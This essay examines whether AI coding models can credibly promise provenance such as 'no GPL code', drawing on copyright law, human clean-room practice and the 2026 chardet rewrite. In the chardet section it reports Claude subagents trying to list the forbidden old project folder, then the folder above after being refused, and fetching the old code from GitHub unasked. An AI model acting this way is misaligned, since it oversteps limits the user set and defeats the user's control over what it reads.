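# Can an AI model credibly guarantee where its output comes from?

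## What is promised when a model's output is said to exclude licensed code?

A provenance constraint is a condition on what a work may derive from. In software, these conditions usually concern licenses. A company that sells a program wants to know that none of it comes from code whose license terms would apply to the whole product. AI models that write code have made this condition harder to state and much harder to check, because a model learns from a vast amount of existing code and its output doesn't show which parts influenced it.

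A firm needs to read files in an old format. It asks a coding model for a parser, the component that reads a file and sorts its contents into usable fields, on the condition that there is "no GPL code in it". The GPL, or GNU General Public License, is the best-known license of the binding kind. The model returns six hundred lines of code and a statement that they contain none. The firm's lawyer has to decide how far to trust that statement. A customer, or whoever wrote an existing GPL parser for the same format, may later have to decide the same thing.

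The way developers train these models gives the lawyer some reason to doubt the assurance. A developer has the model predict each next fragment of a huge collection of text, and after each error slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), a ruling on the coding assistant Copilot by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, the judges follow the complaint in describing a tool that learned statistical patterns from billions of lines of public code and completes a prompt with whatever those patterns make most likely. Each training file slightly changes a great many weights, and each weight is affected by countless files, so the weights contain no list of sources for the firm to check. Models still sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, which researchers call memorization, and the programmers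 suing GitHub gave examples of output nearly identical to code they had written. The model produced the assurance at the end of its answer in the same way as the parser, by predicting text, and not from a record of what it learned from.

### Licenses and copyright

Code is copyrighted as soon as a programmer writes it. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, states that sharing software is therefore illegal unless a license permits it. Licenses differ in their conditions.

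A copyleft license lets anyone use, change and redistribute code, provided they pass on the code, and any program derived from it, under the same terms (GNU Project, *What is Copyleft?*). The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPL, 2007) requires anyone who distributes a modified version to license the entire work under the GPL and make the source available. If a GPL parser becomes part of the firm's product, this requirement could apply to the whole product. The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is a milder form for some libraries, while the Affero GPL (AGPL) also applies to modified programs that run as public services on a server.

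Permissive licenses require much less. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* allows nearly any reuse, including sale, if every copy or substantial portion includes the copyright and permission notices. The firm's condition doesn't cover this requirement. A parser copied from an MIT-licensed project without its notice would contain no GPL code but would still breach the project's license.

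Copyright protects expression, not ideas. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024), a standard jury instruction, lists procedures, systems and methods of operation as ideas, and the US Copyright Office's *Circular 31* adds formulas and algorithms. Anyone may therefore reuse the order in which a program has to read the format's fields, or the algorithm that unpacks its compressed data. Copyright in the GPL parser protects only the original expression in its code, where the author could have written it differently.

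To win a case against the firm, she would have to prove copying. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, she can show that the defendant had access to her work and that the two works are substantially similar in their original elements, or she can show a similarity so striking that copying is the only likely explanation. *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined* defines access as a reasonable opportunity to view or copy the work. A bare possibility is not enough, and a work's mere presence on a website does not prove that it circulated widely. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over the song "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit called independent creation a complete defense, so two programmers who write the same parser without ever seeing each other's work do not infringe.

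All of this assumes that we can ask what the creator had seen. For a model, that means asking both what the developer put into the training data and what the model read while doing the job.

### Four claims in one phrase

"No GPL code in it" can mean four different things.

*Training exclusion* is the claim that the data the model learned from contained no GPL code. A single GPL file in that data makes it false. The natural evidence is the developer's own account of the dataset, but for most models no sufficient account exists. Among the 18 models in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), only StarCoder 2 had its own documented license filter. LLaMA's documentation identified the licenses for one component of its data, and for the remaining models the researchers could not confirm whether GPL code was included. Even an honestly applied filter can fail, because it relies on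 license labels. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) cites a warning from the builders of the Common Pile, a training dataset, about "license laundering," in which people repost copyrighted work under the wrong license and the copy then passes as permissively licensed. Outsiders can also run statistical tests on training data, but according to *Training Witnesses* (2026) these can usually establish only that a developer used some piece of data. The firm wants to know that the developer did not use it, and the paper proposes a way to prove that.

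*Context exclusion* is the claim that the model read no GPL code while doing the task. Coding models now often work as agents that open files and run commands by themselves, so one stray file, such as a GPL parser in the working folder or one fetched from the web, is enough to make the claim false. The evidence is the record of the session. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite copyleft projects with the originals at hand. The prompts, logs and workspace contents revealed that the agent had the original, but nothing they measured in the finished code did. Of the four claims, this one leaves the best evidence, provided that someone kept an unaltered log.

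*Non-resemblance* is only the claim that the parser's text is not similar to GPL code, and one close match refutes it. Anyone who has the parser can test this claim with a similarity tool, without help from the model's developer, which is why people use it so often. But the tester has to choose what code to compare the parser with, and GPL code missing from that collection cannot produce a match. The tester also has to decide how much similarity counts, and Moumoula and colleagues note that no agreed threshold separates copied from independent code.

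*Counterfactual independence* is the claim that the model would have been about as likely to write this parser had the GPL code never been in its training data. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, gives the comparison a precise form. Let D be the training data and c a protected work, and write scrub(D, c) for what remains of D after the removal of c and everything that stems from it, adaptations included. Train one model on D and another on scrub(D, c), and have the same user work with each in the same way. For an output z, the claim is then

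P(z | D) ≈ P(z | scrub(D, c)),

where each side is the probability that the user ends up with z. For the firm, c has to stand for the whole body of GPL code. Suppose that a certain checksum routine turns up in one run out of twenty when GPL code is in the data, and in one out of a billion when it is not. The claim is false for that routine. If the routine turns up once in twenty runs either way, because the format's specification all but dictates it, the claim holds, however much the routine looks like somebody's GPL code. No single output can settle the matter, since the claim is about probabilities. The direct evidence would come from training the second model and sampling from both, and for a large model almost nobody can afford that. What remains is estimation.

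### How the claims come apart

Four ways in which the firm's parser might have come about show how little one claim implies about another.

| How the parser came about | Training exclusion | Context exclusion | Non-resemblance | Counterfactual independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on permissive code rewrites a GPL parser that it finds in the workspace | holds | fails | may hold | holds |
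| A model trained on all public code works from the format's specification and writes what any programmer would write | fails | holds | may fail | holds |
| The same model, with the same specification, takes over an unusual error-recovery scheme from a GPL parser but words it differently | fails | holds | may hold | fails |
| A model trained only on permissive code works from the specification, and the format forces it into the same code as a GPL parser | holds | holds | fails | holds |

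The case in the first row happens in practice. Moumoula and colleagues asked agents for 54 ground-up rewrites of six copyleft projects, with the original in the workspace each time. On JPlag, which measures how much two programs' structures overlap, 42 of the rewrites scored below 25% similarity to the original and six scored below 5%.

The difference between exposure to licensed code and resemblance to it has already mattered in a public dispute. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a widely used Python library that detects character encodings, released a new version under the MIT license after twenty years under the LGPL, and presented it as a ground-up rewrite made with a coding agent. The original author objected that the LGPL still applied because the people who made the rewrite had been exposed to the original code. The maintainer replied with a JPlag score showing at most 1.29%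 similarity. That score measures resemblance, so it does not answer an objection about exposure. Moumoula and colleagues consider it equally compatible with an independent implementation and with a rewrite made with the original at hand.

Training exclusion implies counterfactual independence, and none of the other claims implies another. If nothing in the training data stems from GPL code, scrubbing the data changes nothing, so the two probabilities in Cohen's comparison are the same. Counterfactual independence does not imply training exclusion, as the second row shows. It also does not cover the workspace, because an agent that copies an open GPL file would copy it just as readily if the file had never been in its training data. A firm that wants a parser with no influence from GPL code therefore needs context exclusion plus one of the two claims about training. Non-resemblance is the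 easiest claim to test, but it cannot replace context exclusion or a claim about training.

### When such a promise is credible

A promise is credible here if someone who distrusts the promiser can check it, or if the promiser loses something when it turns out to be false.

A claim can be checked only if something could refute it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments. It compares the situation with air travel, where passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, regardless of its publicity. The firm's phrase does not meet this definition, because nobody can tell what would count against it until the firm picks one of the four readings.

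The other way to make a promise credible is to have something to lose if it is false. The economist Schelling notes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person who shows his tax return to prove his income is easier to believe because fraud carries a penalty. In discussing threats, he adds that people can pledge their reputation or bind themselves by contract, and that any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment. Vague wording is such a loophole. If a vendor promises "no GPL code" and then has to admit that its training data contains a GPL file, it can reply that it meant the output. Penalties also require some chance of detection, so while the training data stays secret, a vendor risks little by promising that it excluded licensed code from training.

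The model cannot supply either element, because it has no assets to forfeit and its assurance gives the lawyer nothing to inspect. A person or company has to make the promise, and which one depends on the claim. Only the model's developer can vouch that licensed code was excluded from training, while whoever ran the session has to vouch that it was excluded from the context. The firm that buys the parser may need promises from both.

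### Infringement and origin

Whether the parser infringes copyright and where it came from are separate questions, but people on both sides of these disputes confuse them. In the Led Zeppelin case, the jury found that two members of the band had access to the earlier song, but that "Stairway to Heaven" was not similar to the earlier song's original elements. That ended the jury's copyright analysis, so the jurors never had to decide whether the band had drawn on the earlier song.

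Lawful code can break a provenance promise in the same way. Suppose the agent opens a GPL parser, sees how it recovers from damaged records, and writes fresh code that uses the same method. Copyright does not protect methods. The GPL defines modifying a work as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", so if the agent copied nothing protected, the license does not apply. The new parser still derives from GPL code in the ordinary sense of the word, and a promise of context exclusion is false. The GPL also sets no conditions on people who run and modify the code without passing copies on. A firm that uses its parser only in-house could therefore paste in an entire GPL parser and violate only its own rule.

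Output can also be unlawful without containing any GPL code, as when a parser is copied from a competitor's proprietary code. Cohen points out that infringement is generally a matter of strict liability, so the firm may be liable even if it acted in good faith. Counterfactual independence is not in itself a legal defense. Cohen cites an objection by the researchers Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann that a copier cannot defend himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied the same work from somewhere else.

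The burden of proof also differs. In court, the GPL parser's author must prove copying, and if she cannot, the firm wins. A customer whose contract promises a parser free of GPL code can ask the firm to show that the parser contains none.

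## How does a clean room make independent work believable among people?

Software companies had to account for the origin of their code long before models wrote any. The most trusted way to do so is the clean room, which keeps the people who write a new program away from the program it is meant to replace. Companies need it because people can copy without realizing it. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, part of a 2002 treatise by Lee Hollaar, gives the example of George Harrison, whom a court held liable because his "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", a song he had heard years before. A programmer who has read the GPL parser and then writes another for the same format is in Harrison's position. He may believe that the new code is all his own, but he cannot prove it.

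### Two teams and a wall

Suppose the firm that needs a parser employs programmers instead of a model. A first group, often called the dirty team, studies the GPL parser. It may read the source code, run the program on test files or work from the manuals. It then writes a functional specification covering the format's fields and their order, the checksum, and how the program must handle a damaged record. Copyright protects none of that, but the team must leave out the way the original author put it into code.

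A lawyer then checks the specification for protected expression. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft guide by a group of trade-secret lawyers, describes a version in which a monitor does this job. If the monitor finds forbidden material, they send the specification back to the dirty team, and they pass it on to the programmers on the other side only when none remains. The programmers' questions, and the answers to them, can also go through the monitor.

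Those programmers, the clean team, write the new parser from the specification. None of them has seen the original's source code, and Digital Law Online recommends using programmers who have never seen any aspect of the original program.

The rest of the procedure is mostly record-keeping. The Sedona Conference suggests questionnaires about each candidate's work history, dated lists of who joined and left the team, and a log of every document the team consulted. Members sign a promise to follow the rules, and at the end the company may ask them to attest that they used nothing forbidden. If someone turns out to have seen the original, the company can remove that person, quarantine the affected material or, in a bad case, start again with new people.

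A clean room keeps only the original program's expression out of the new one. The specification still comes from the GPL program, so even a perfect clean room would not satisfy a customer who wanted a parser with no influence from GPL code.

### From the IBM PC to Altai

The best-known clean rooms produced substitutes for the BIOS of the IBM personal computer, the built-in program through which other software reaches the hardware. Rival manufacturers needed a BIOS that behaved like IBM's so that their machines could run the same programs. Digital Law Online notes that IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a technical manual. The dirty team could therefore get the code easily, but the clean team was harder to staff because any programmer might have read the manual. The manufacturers needed programmers who hadn't read it and a procedure to keep them from seeing the code.

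A clean room served a different purpose in *NEC v. Intel*, where Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode of Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors, the instructions inside a chip that make it run. During the trial, the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that an engineer had written his own microcode after receiving the hardware but neither company's microcode. NEC called the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. If someone who has never seen Intel's code writes something close to it, the design of the chip is enough to explain the similarity. The engineer served as a control, as a model trained without the protected work does for Cohen, but he was only one person, and the two sides disagreed about what his code showed.

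Judge William Gray ruled in 1989 that NEC had not infringed. According to Smarter MSP, a trade site, the court treated the clean-room microcode as "persuasive evidence". But Intel would have lost even without that evidence. Gray also found that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some licensees distributed chips without a copyright notice (Los Angeles Times, *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*).

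Judge Walker (1992) describes a theft of source code in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, an opinion for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The programmer Claude Arney left Computer Associates for Altai in 1984 and took with him the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let one scheduling program run on several IBM operating systems. He built a similar component for Altai, called OSCAR, and copied about 30% of OSCAR's code from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew until Computer Associates sued in 1988.

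Altai then locked Arney's copy away and excluded him from the project. It gave a description of the operating-system services involved to eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR, and they replaced the copied parts in about six months. The trial court awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for the old version. It found that the new one did not infringe, and the appeals court agreed.

The judges assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER during the rewrite and asked only whether the new program was substantially similar to it, so they never decided whether the isolation had worked. The precautions helped Altai because they led to code with virtually no lines in common with ADAPTER, not because the court accepted them as proof that the eight programmers had not seen it.

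### Altai's three-step test

Computer Associates argued that the two programs were still alike in structure. To settle such claims, Walker set out a test that lawyers now call abstraction-filtration-comparison. Imagine that the GPL parser contains this function:

```python
def read_record(f):
    size = int.from_bytes(f.read(2), "big")
    body = f.read(size)
    check = f.read(1)[0]
    if sum(body) % 256 == check:
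        return body
    return mend(body, grade(body))
```

The last line deals with damaged records. `grade` sorts them into "bruised", "torn" and "lost", and `mend` runs each kind through its own chain of small repair functions.

The first step, abstraction, breaks the original program into levels. The lowest level is the seven lines as written. The second is the function's inputs and outputs. The third is an outline (read a record, check it, repair it if necessary), and the highest is the program's purpose, to read files in the old format.

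Filtration removes whatever copyright doesn't protect at each level. The function's purpose and outline go because they are ideas. Filtration also removes elements that compatibility or other outside factors dictate. For example, every parser has to read a two-byte length, then the data, then a one-byte checksum, because the format stores them in that order. Where efficiency leaves only one or two workable ways to write something, the expression "merges" with the idea and is removed too. So are public-domain material and standard techniques, such as the call that turns two bytes into a number. Only the design behind the function's last line might survive, meaning the three particular grades and the arrangement of the repair functions, provided that other designs would have worked equally well. A court could still call that design a method and filter it out. Walker quotes an earlier judge,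 Learned Hand, who thought that nobody would ever fix the boundary between idea and expression.

In the comparison, the court looks for the surviving parts in the accused program and asks how important they are to the original as a whole. A rival parser might infringe if it has the same three grades and the same chains of repair functions, even if it shares no line with the original. If it handles damage in its own way, it has taken nothing protected, even if its first six lines match exactly.

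In Altai's case hardly anything survived. The operating system and the programs that the component had to serve determined which services ADAPTER and OSCAR both required, and the similarity between their organization charts was too obvious to count. A few parameter lists and macros (single instructions that set off a sequence of operations) resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but they contributed too little to the program to matter. Walker also reasoned that because programmers everywhere aim for efficiency, an efficient structure shared by two programs is as much evidence of independent work as of copying, so courts should disregard it. This reasoning supports NEC's use of its engineer.

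### The law does not require a clean room

The engineers at Connectix did not use a clean room. They wanted PlayStation games to run on ordinary computers, so they extracted the BIOS from a console they had bought, watched it run, and disassembled parts of it, translating the machine code into a form people can read. They kept using Sony's BIOS while they wrote their own. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp*, Judge Canby (2000) held for the Ninth Circuit that this copying was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, because the engineers had no other way to reach the program's unprotected functions. Sony did not contend that the finished product contained infringing material. Connectix won its appeal on the copyright claim even though a promise of context exclusion would have been false from the first week.

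The Ninth Circuit had taken the same position in 1992. A trial judge had faulted the game maker Accolade for disassembling Sega's software when it could have "programmed in a 'clean room'", as Microprocessor Report quotes her. The appeals court sided with Accolade and called the disassembly fair use (Owens, 1993, *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?*). Trade-secret law generally doesn't require a clean room either, and The Sedona Conference warns that having or lacking one doesn't settle whether a company worked independently.

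A clean room gives a company a better position in a lawsuit. According to Owens, companies use clean rooms to make copying harder for a plaintiff to prove. A clean room can take two teams months or years of work, the law firm Reed Smith points out, and it provides no defense against a patent claim. Altai's rewrite also didn't dispose of the trade-secret claim. The appeals court sent it back to the trial court because the new OSCAR might still have contained secrets that Arney brought with him, and Altai knew about the theft by the time of the rewrite.

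### Why the evidence persuades

A person is exposed to a program's source code at a particular time, by opening a file or a manual, so a company can log who had access. It can also choose people who have not seen the code. Even a well-read programmer has seen only a small fraction of the world's code, so for most programs there are plenty of competent people who have never seen the source.

People can also testify. In the Connectix case, the engineer Eric Traut admitted in a deposition, which is sworn testimony before trial, that using Sony's BIOS had been easier than first writing their own. He also said he had sometimes disassembled parts of it only because that was the fastest way to fix a bug. Neither answer helped his employer, which makes them more believable. Someone who lies under oath risks prosecution. The signed statements also give every member of a clean team something to lose,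 much like the tax return in Schelling's example.

The code may contradict the witnesses' testimony. In *E.F. Johnson v. Uniden*, a mobile radio case that Owens describes, the defendant's program contained the same errors and unnecessary instructions as the plaintiff's. A team that works only from a specification has no reason to repeat another program's mistakes. Owens advises software companies to hide useless instructions in their programs so that copying can be detected.

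### How the wall fails

The specification is the weak point, because it passes from the dirty team to the clean team. If the dirty team writes that the new parser should grade damaged records as bruised, torn or lost, the clean team will reproduce the original author's design without seeing any of her code. The clean room then depends on a reviewer to catch such material. The Sedona Conference notes that an outside reviewer is more independent but may not know the technology well enough to recognize protected material, while an insider who knows it may favor the company. It also cites a 2014 trade-secret case in which UPI Semiconductor had hired outside firms to create new chip designs. A federal appeals court still found evidence of contamination and did not accept the arrangement as a clean room.

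Undisclosed exposure is harder to guard against. If a customer had asked Altai in 1987 whether OSCAR contained a competitor's code, the colleague who had recruited Arney could have sworn in good faith that it did not. Arney had already broken his written agreements with Computer Associates when he took the code, so signing another agreement might not have stopped him. A questionnaire reveals only what people remember and are willing to admit.

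A programmer who honestly denies having seen a piece of open-source code may still be wrong, because the code is on public websites and they may have read part of it years ago without noticing whose it was. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker discusses an extreme case, in which the maintainer who had chardet rewritten had worked on the old version for more than a decade. But she considers the problem common to all reimplementations of open-source software, because no company can completely shield a developer from public code.

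## Can a coding model work in a clean room?

Unnoticed exposure to public code is a problem for human clean rooms, and it is normal for a coding model because it happens in training. The same project can then appear again in the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on directly during a session: its instructions, the files it opens, the web pages it fetches and the output of the commands it runs. Whoever runs the session can control and record what enters the context, but not what went into the training data, which the developer assembled months earlier and usually keeps secret.

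### What Claude read during the chardet rewrite

The best-documented attempt at a clean room with a model is the rewrite of chardet, the Python library whose relicensing caused the dispute of March 2026. Chardet detects a text's character encoding, the scheme that translates its bytes into letters. Mark Pilgrim wrote the Python version in 2006, starting from Mozilla's C++ code, and Dan Blanchard took over maintenance in 2012. Mozilla's code came with the LGPL license, which kept chardet out of the standard library, the modules that come with every Python installation.

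Blanchard wanted a replacement without that license. His requirements included "Not based on any GPL or LGPL code", a provenance constraint much like the firm's. He also wanted to keep chardet's name and its API, the functions and settings through which other programs use it. These requirements were hard to satisfy together, because the surest way to learn how an old setting behaves is to read the old code.

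He gave the work to Claude, Anthropic's model, running in Claude Code, a tool that lets it edit files and run commands. The rewrite took five days, and he thought it would have taken him months alone. He had also known the old code for more than a decade, and he hoped the new code would draw less on his memory of it if Claude chose how to implement his specifications. He told Claude not to use GPL or LGPL source code and not to look at the existing chardet. He started it in an empty repository, where it needed his permission to run any command except git commands, which manage versions of code.

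After the release, Blanchard published the transcripts of the sessions and listed each time Claude had tried to read the old code:

| Date | Old material | Who started it | What Claude took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | The whole project folder | A subagent | Nothing, because Blanchard refused |
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | Character substitutions and a mapping of encodings to languages |
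| 26 February | `__init__.py` from two old versions | Claude, for a speed comparison that Blanchard had requested | Names and types of parameters |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` | Subagents | A threshold, a table of renamed encodings, default settings |

A subagent is a helper that the model starts to handle part of a task. On the first day, one subagent tried to list all the files in Blanchard's copy of the old chardet. When he refused, it tried to list the folder above. The attempts ended after he moved the new repository to another part of the disk. Two days later, other subagents looking into how some old settings worked fetched the old code from GitHub without being asked. They read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, the file that coordinates the old detection process, and its full text was in the context while Claude generated code.

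Blanchard calls this exactly the kind of exposure he was trying to avoid, but points out that Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier and was now only adding a compatibility layer. Git timestamps each saved piece of code, so outsiders can check the order of events. An engine saved on 25 February cannot have come from a file Claude first read on 27 February, although any later changes to the engine would need a separate check.

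Blanchard also notes that git attributes 510 of the file's 567 lines to him and only 32 to Pilgrim. This is weaker evidence, because git credits a line to whoever changed it last, and he says the file contains design patterns from Mozilla's code. For the three files he showed Claude on purpose, authorship is a better argument. He wrote nearly all of them, so he can relicense his own work as he likes. But he had published them as part of an LGPL project, so a promise that Claude read no LGPL code would have been false from the start.

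The transcripts support the narrower claim that Claude never opened the files containing the old detection methods themselves, such as the state machines and frequency tables.

Without the transcripts, outsiders would have understood the work differently. In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that he had started in an "empty repository with no access to the old source tree". The next day, Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, pointed out that the published plan had Claude consult `charsets.py`. Another developer, Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, believed that Blanchard had shown the model only the API and the test suite. There is no reason to doubt Blanchard's or Ronacher's good faith, but both accounts were incomplete.

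### What Claude could recall without reading anything

Claude could describe the old detection methods even though it never opened those files. Blanchard asked it to explain the library's architecture in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. He published the answer, which runs to many pages, in *chardet architecture regurgitation*.

It explains that the old library runs a set of "probers" side by side, most of which handle a single encoding. A prober for an encoding such as UTF-8 feeds the text through a state machine, a table of rules that tracks whether the bytes seen so far are valid. If several encodings remain possible, the library compares how common the resulting characters are in the language concerned. One of Claude's examples uses the two bytes C4 and E3. In UTF-8, C4 must be followed by one continuation byte, and E3 isn't one, so the UTF-8 prober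 rules out its encoding. In the Chinese encoding GB2312, the same pair is a valid character, 你 ("you"), so that encoding remains possible. Claude also gave the confidence threshold, 0.2, below which the library normally discards a result.

Blanchard checked the answer against version 5.2.0, the latest available when Anthropic trained the model. Claude got the hierarchy of prober classes wrong, left out three probers and gave an incorrect formula for UTF-8 confidence. It also invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for states that appear in the code only as numbers. Blanchard concludes that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but did not hold a reliable copy of the source.

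The errors make it less likely that Claude could have reproduced whole files from memory. But they come from one answer to one request, and other prompts might have drawn out more. A job candidate who gave such an answer on a clean-room questionnaire would be kept off the clean team.

The answer doesn't prove that Anthropic trained Claude on chardet's source. Chardet is based on a Mozilla research paper, so a model could have learned much of the design from descriptions. Blanchard assumes Claude was trained on the source, and Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, says that the training data "surely" included every earlier version. Willison thinks training on the source is very likely but sees no way to confirm it.

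The subagents found the threshold value, 0.20, in `universaldetector.py`, and the transcript records that source. But Claude could have supplied the same number from memory during the rewrite. The transcript would then have shown the number in the new code but not where it came from.

### Pilgrim's objection and Blanchard's reply

Pilgrim, who had withdrawn from the public internet in 2011, reappeared on GitHub two days after the release to say that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project. He argued that this was not a clean room because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no new rights.

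His objection is about people's exposure to the old code. Blanchard's knowledge of it would have been fine if he had done only the dirty team's job. But he also did the clean team's job by reviewing, testing and revising every part of the new program, and no monitor checked what he brought into it from the old code.

Blanchard conceded that the traditional separation had not existed, but answered that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself". Its purpose is to produce code that does not derive from the original, and he argued that he could show this directly by measuring how little the two versions had in common. Corbet doubts that this measurement is enough. If a model translated chardet into the programming language Lisp, he writes, a comparison would find little similarity, yet most people would still say the new code derived from the old.

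On the license, Blanchard has the stronger argument, since US courts have never required a clean room. Willison quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL and saw no basis for concluding that the new chardet must be under the LGPL. Fontana noted that nobody had identified any copyrightable material from earlier versions in it. Meeker thinks this is probably correct. But Blanchard had also required that the new code not be based on LGPL code, and a low similarity score cannot show that he met that requirement.

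Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, also defended programs like the new chardet. In a comment Blanchard quotes, he advised against rejecting them over legal risk if someone has verified that they share little with other works. He compared AI to a blender that mixes so much human knowledge that nobody can recognize any single source in the result. The comparison fits chardet poorly in one respect, because Claude could describe that library in detail, including its threshold.

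Ronacher invokes the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship remains the same once its owners have replaced every plank. He finds chardet easier to judge, because if you throw away all the code and start again, "it's a new ship". He admits that he is very biased, having wanted a chardet without the LGPL for years. His argument is convincing about the code itself, but a model can discard all the old code and still remember its design.

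The dispute remains open. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, posted as bkuhn that he was leading an analysis of the case and that it would take a long time. Meanwhile, he advised anyone who uses chardet commercially to call a lawyer.

### A compiler built without the internet

Anthropic had used the clean-room label a few weeks earlier, on 5 February 2026, for a much larger program. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines that can compile the Linux kernel, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini calls this a clean-room implementation because Claude never had internet access during the work.

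Cutting the connection is a stronger barrier than Blanchard's, because it works even if a subagent ignores its instructions and nobody is watching. But it can't keep out what is already on the machine. When the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini had them compile most of its files with GCC, the GNU Project's compiler, and the rest with their own. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files their own compiler had handled. GCC is GPL software, though the agents could use it without seeing its source. Linux is also under the GPL, and its source code had to be on the machine for the agents to compile it. It may well be true that Claude read no other compiler's source in this project, but the claim that it read no GPL code would be much harder to defend.

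The programmer antirez thought Carlini was right to deny the agents internet access and the source code of other compilers. He would have given them more of other material, such as processor documentation and research papers, and still called it a clean room. The human procedure also lets the clean team use any general knowledge that does not come from the original's code.

Techzine reports that the clean-room label is controversial because the model had learned from large amounts of data before the project began. GCC's source has been public for decades, so that data very likely included some of it. The compiler itself is little evidence of whether the model had learned the general principles of compilers or absorbed many compilers built on them. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, called it a competent textbook implementation, according to Willison (2026), and one would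 expect that result equally in either case.

### Two teams made of bots

Malus comes closest to the traditional arrangement. Dylan Ayrey, the founder of a software company, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations, presented it at the open-source conference FOSDEM in 2026. Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026) describes two groups of bots. The first studies the public documentation of an open-source package and writes a specification, and the second writes new code from that specification. The customer receives "legally-distinct" code and, the makers say, can ignore the original license.

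404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* found that Malus, though satire, does what it advertises and belongs to a real company that makes money from it. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source into the Public Domain* instead treated the Malus site as a mock-up of a fake service.

The arrangement has a flaw that two human teams would not have. If the second group of bots runs on an ordinary coding model, that model was probably trained on the package the customer wants to replace, since training data commonly includes open-source packages. The wall keeps the original code out of the specification, but the second group could still reproduce it from the model's training. Malus could avoid this only by using a model trained without the package.

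### Copying a program whose source is secret

The ArtCraft programs avoid part of this problem. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas announced free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. He built them with Claude Opus 5.5 and called them clean-room replacements. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) quotes him calling them a "super early alpha".

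Adobe sells these programs without their source code, so unless the code has leaked, a model is far less likely to have learned from it than from chardet or GCC. In this case, training exclusion is plausible without any help from the model's developer, but it covers only Adobe's code. Free image editors such as GIMP, which is under the GPL, do much of the same work as Photoshop, and their source is public. A program could therefore contain nothing from Adobe and still draw heavily on GPL code, which would matter to the firm but not to Adobe.

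Secret source code also makes the context harder to assess. In *Recreating Adobe*, the legal scholar Guadamuz (2026) reports that ArtCraft's makers say they worked from public specifications, such as Adobe's description of the Photoshop file format, and from watching how the programs behave. But models have become good at reading decompiled code, a rough reconstruction of the source code from the program a company sells. An agent that reads a decompiled Photoshop has seen the original in another form, as the Connectix engineers had when they disassembled Sony's BIOS. Guadamuz writes that it is unclear how much of ArtCraft Claude wrote and whether the claimed process would stand up to scrutiny.

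He also asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities. It replied that it cannot always tell whether its code resembles code from its training, so it cannot guarantee "clean" output. That reply is also generated text and proves nothing by itself.

### What isolation and a log can establish

Evidence of what entered a model's context can be better than evidence of what a person has read. Nobody can list everything a programmer has read, even in the past week, but everything that enters a model's context passes through software that can save it. If the firm runs its agent on a machine with no network connection, lists the files on that machine and saves the full text of every session, the lawyer can search the record for the GPL parser. PHALUS, an open-source copy of the Malus pipeline, is built around this combination of isolation and an audit trail.

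The record has to cover the subagents, since one of them caused the worst breach in the chardet rewrite. It also has to include the specification and every message from the people involved, so the lawyer can read exactly what the model received.

Contamination is also easier to repair than in a human team. Each of Carlini's agents started in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier sessions. Similarly, if a subagent opened the GPL parser, the firm could discard that session, delete the code it produced and have the agent redo that part in a fresh session.

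Someone still has to vouch that the record is complete. Blanchard published his own transcripts and says he redacted nothing. They include enough damaging material to make this believable, but an outsider cannot rule out a missing session. People can also change records later for innocent reasons. The original release note listed the new chardet as MIT-licensed. Blanchard later switched to 0BSD, a license with almost no conditions, and chardet's changelog now lists the same release as 0BSD-licensed. He is open about the change, but a log used as evidence needs protection against such edits, ideally by having someone other than the firm hold it.

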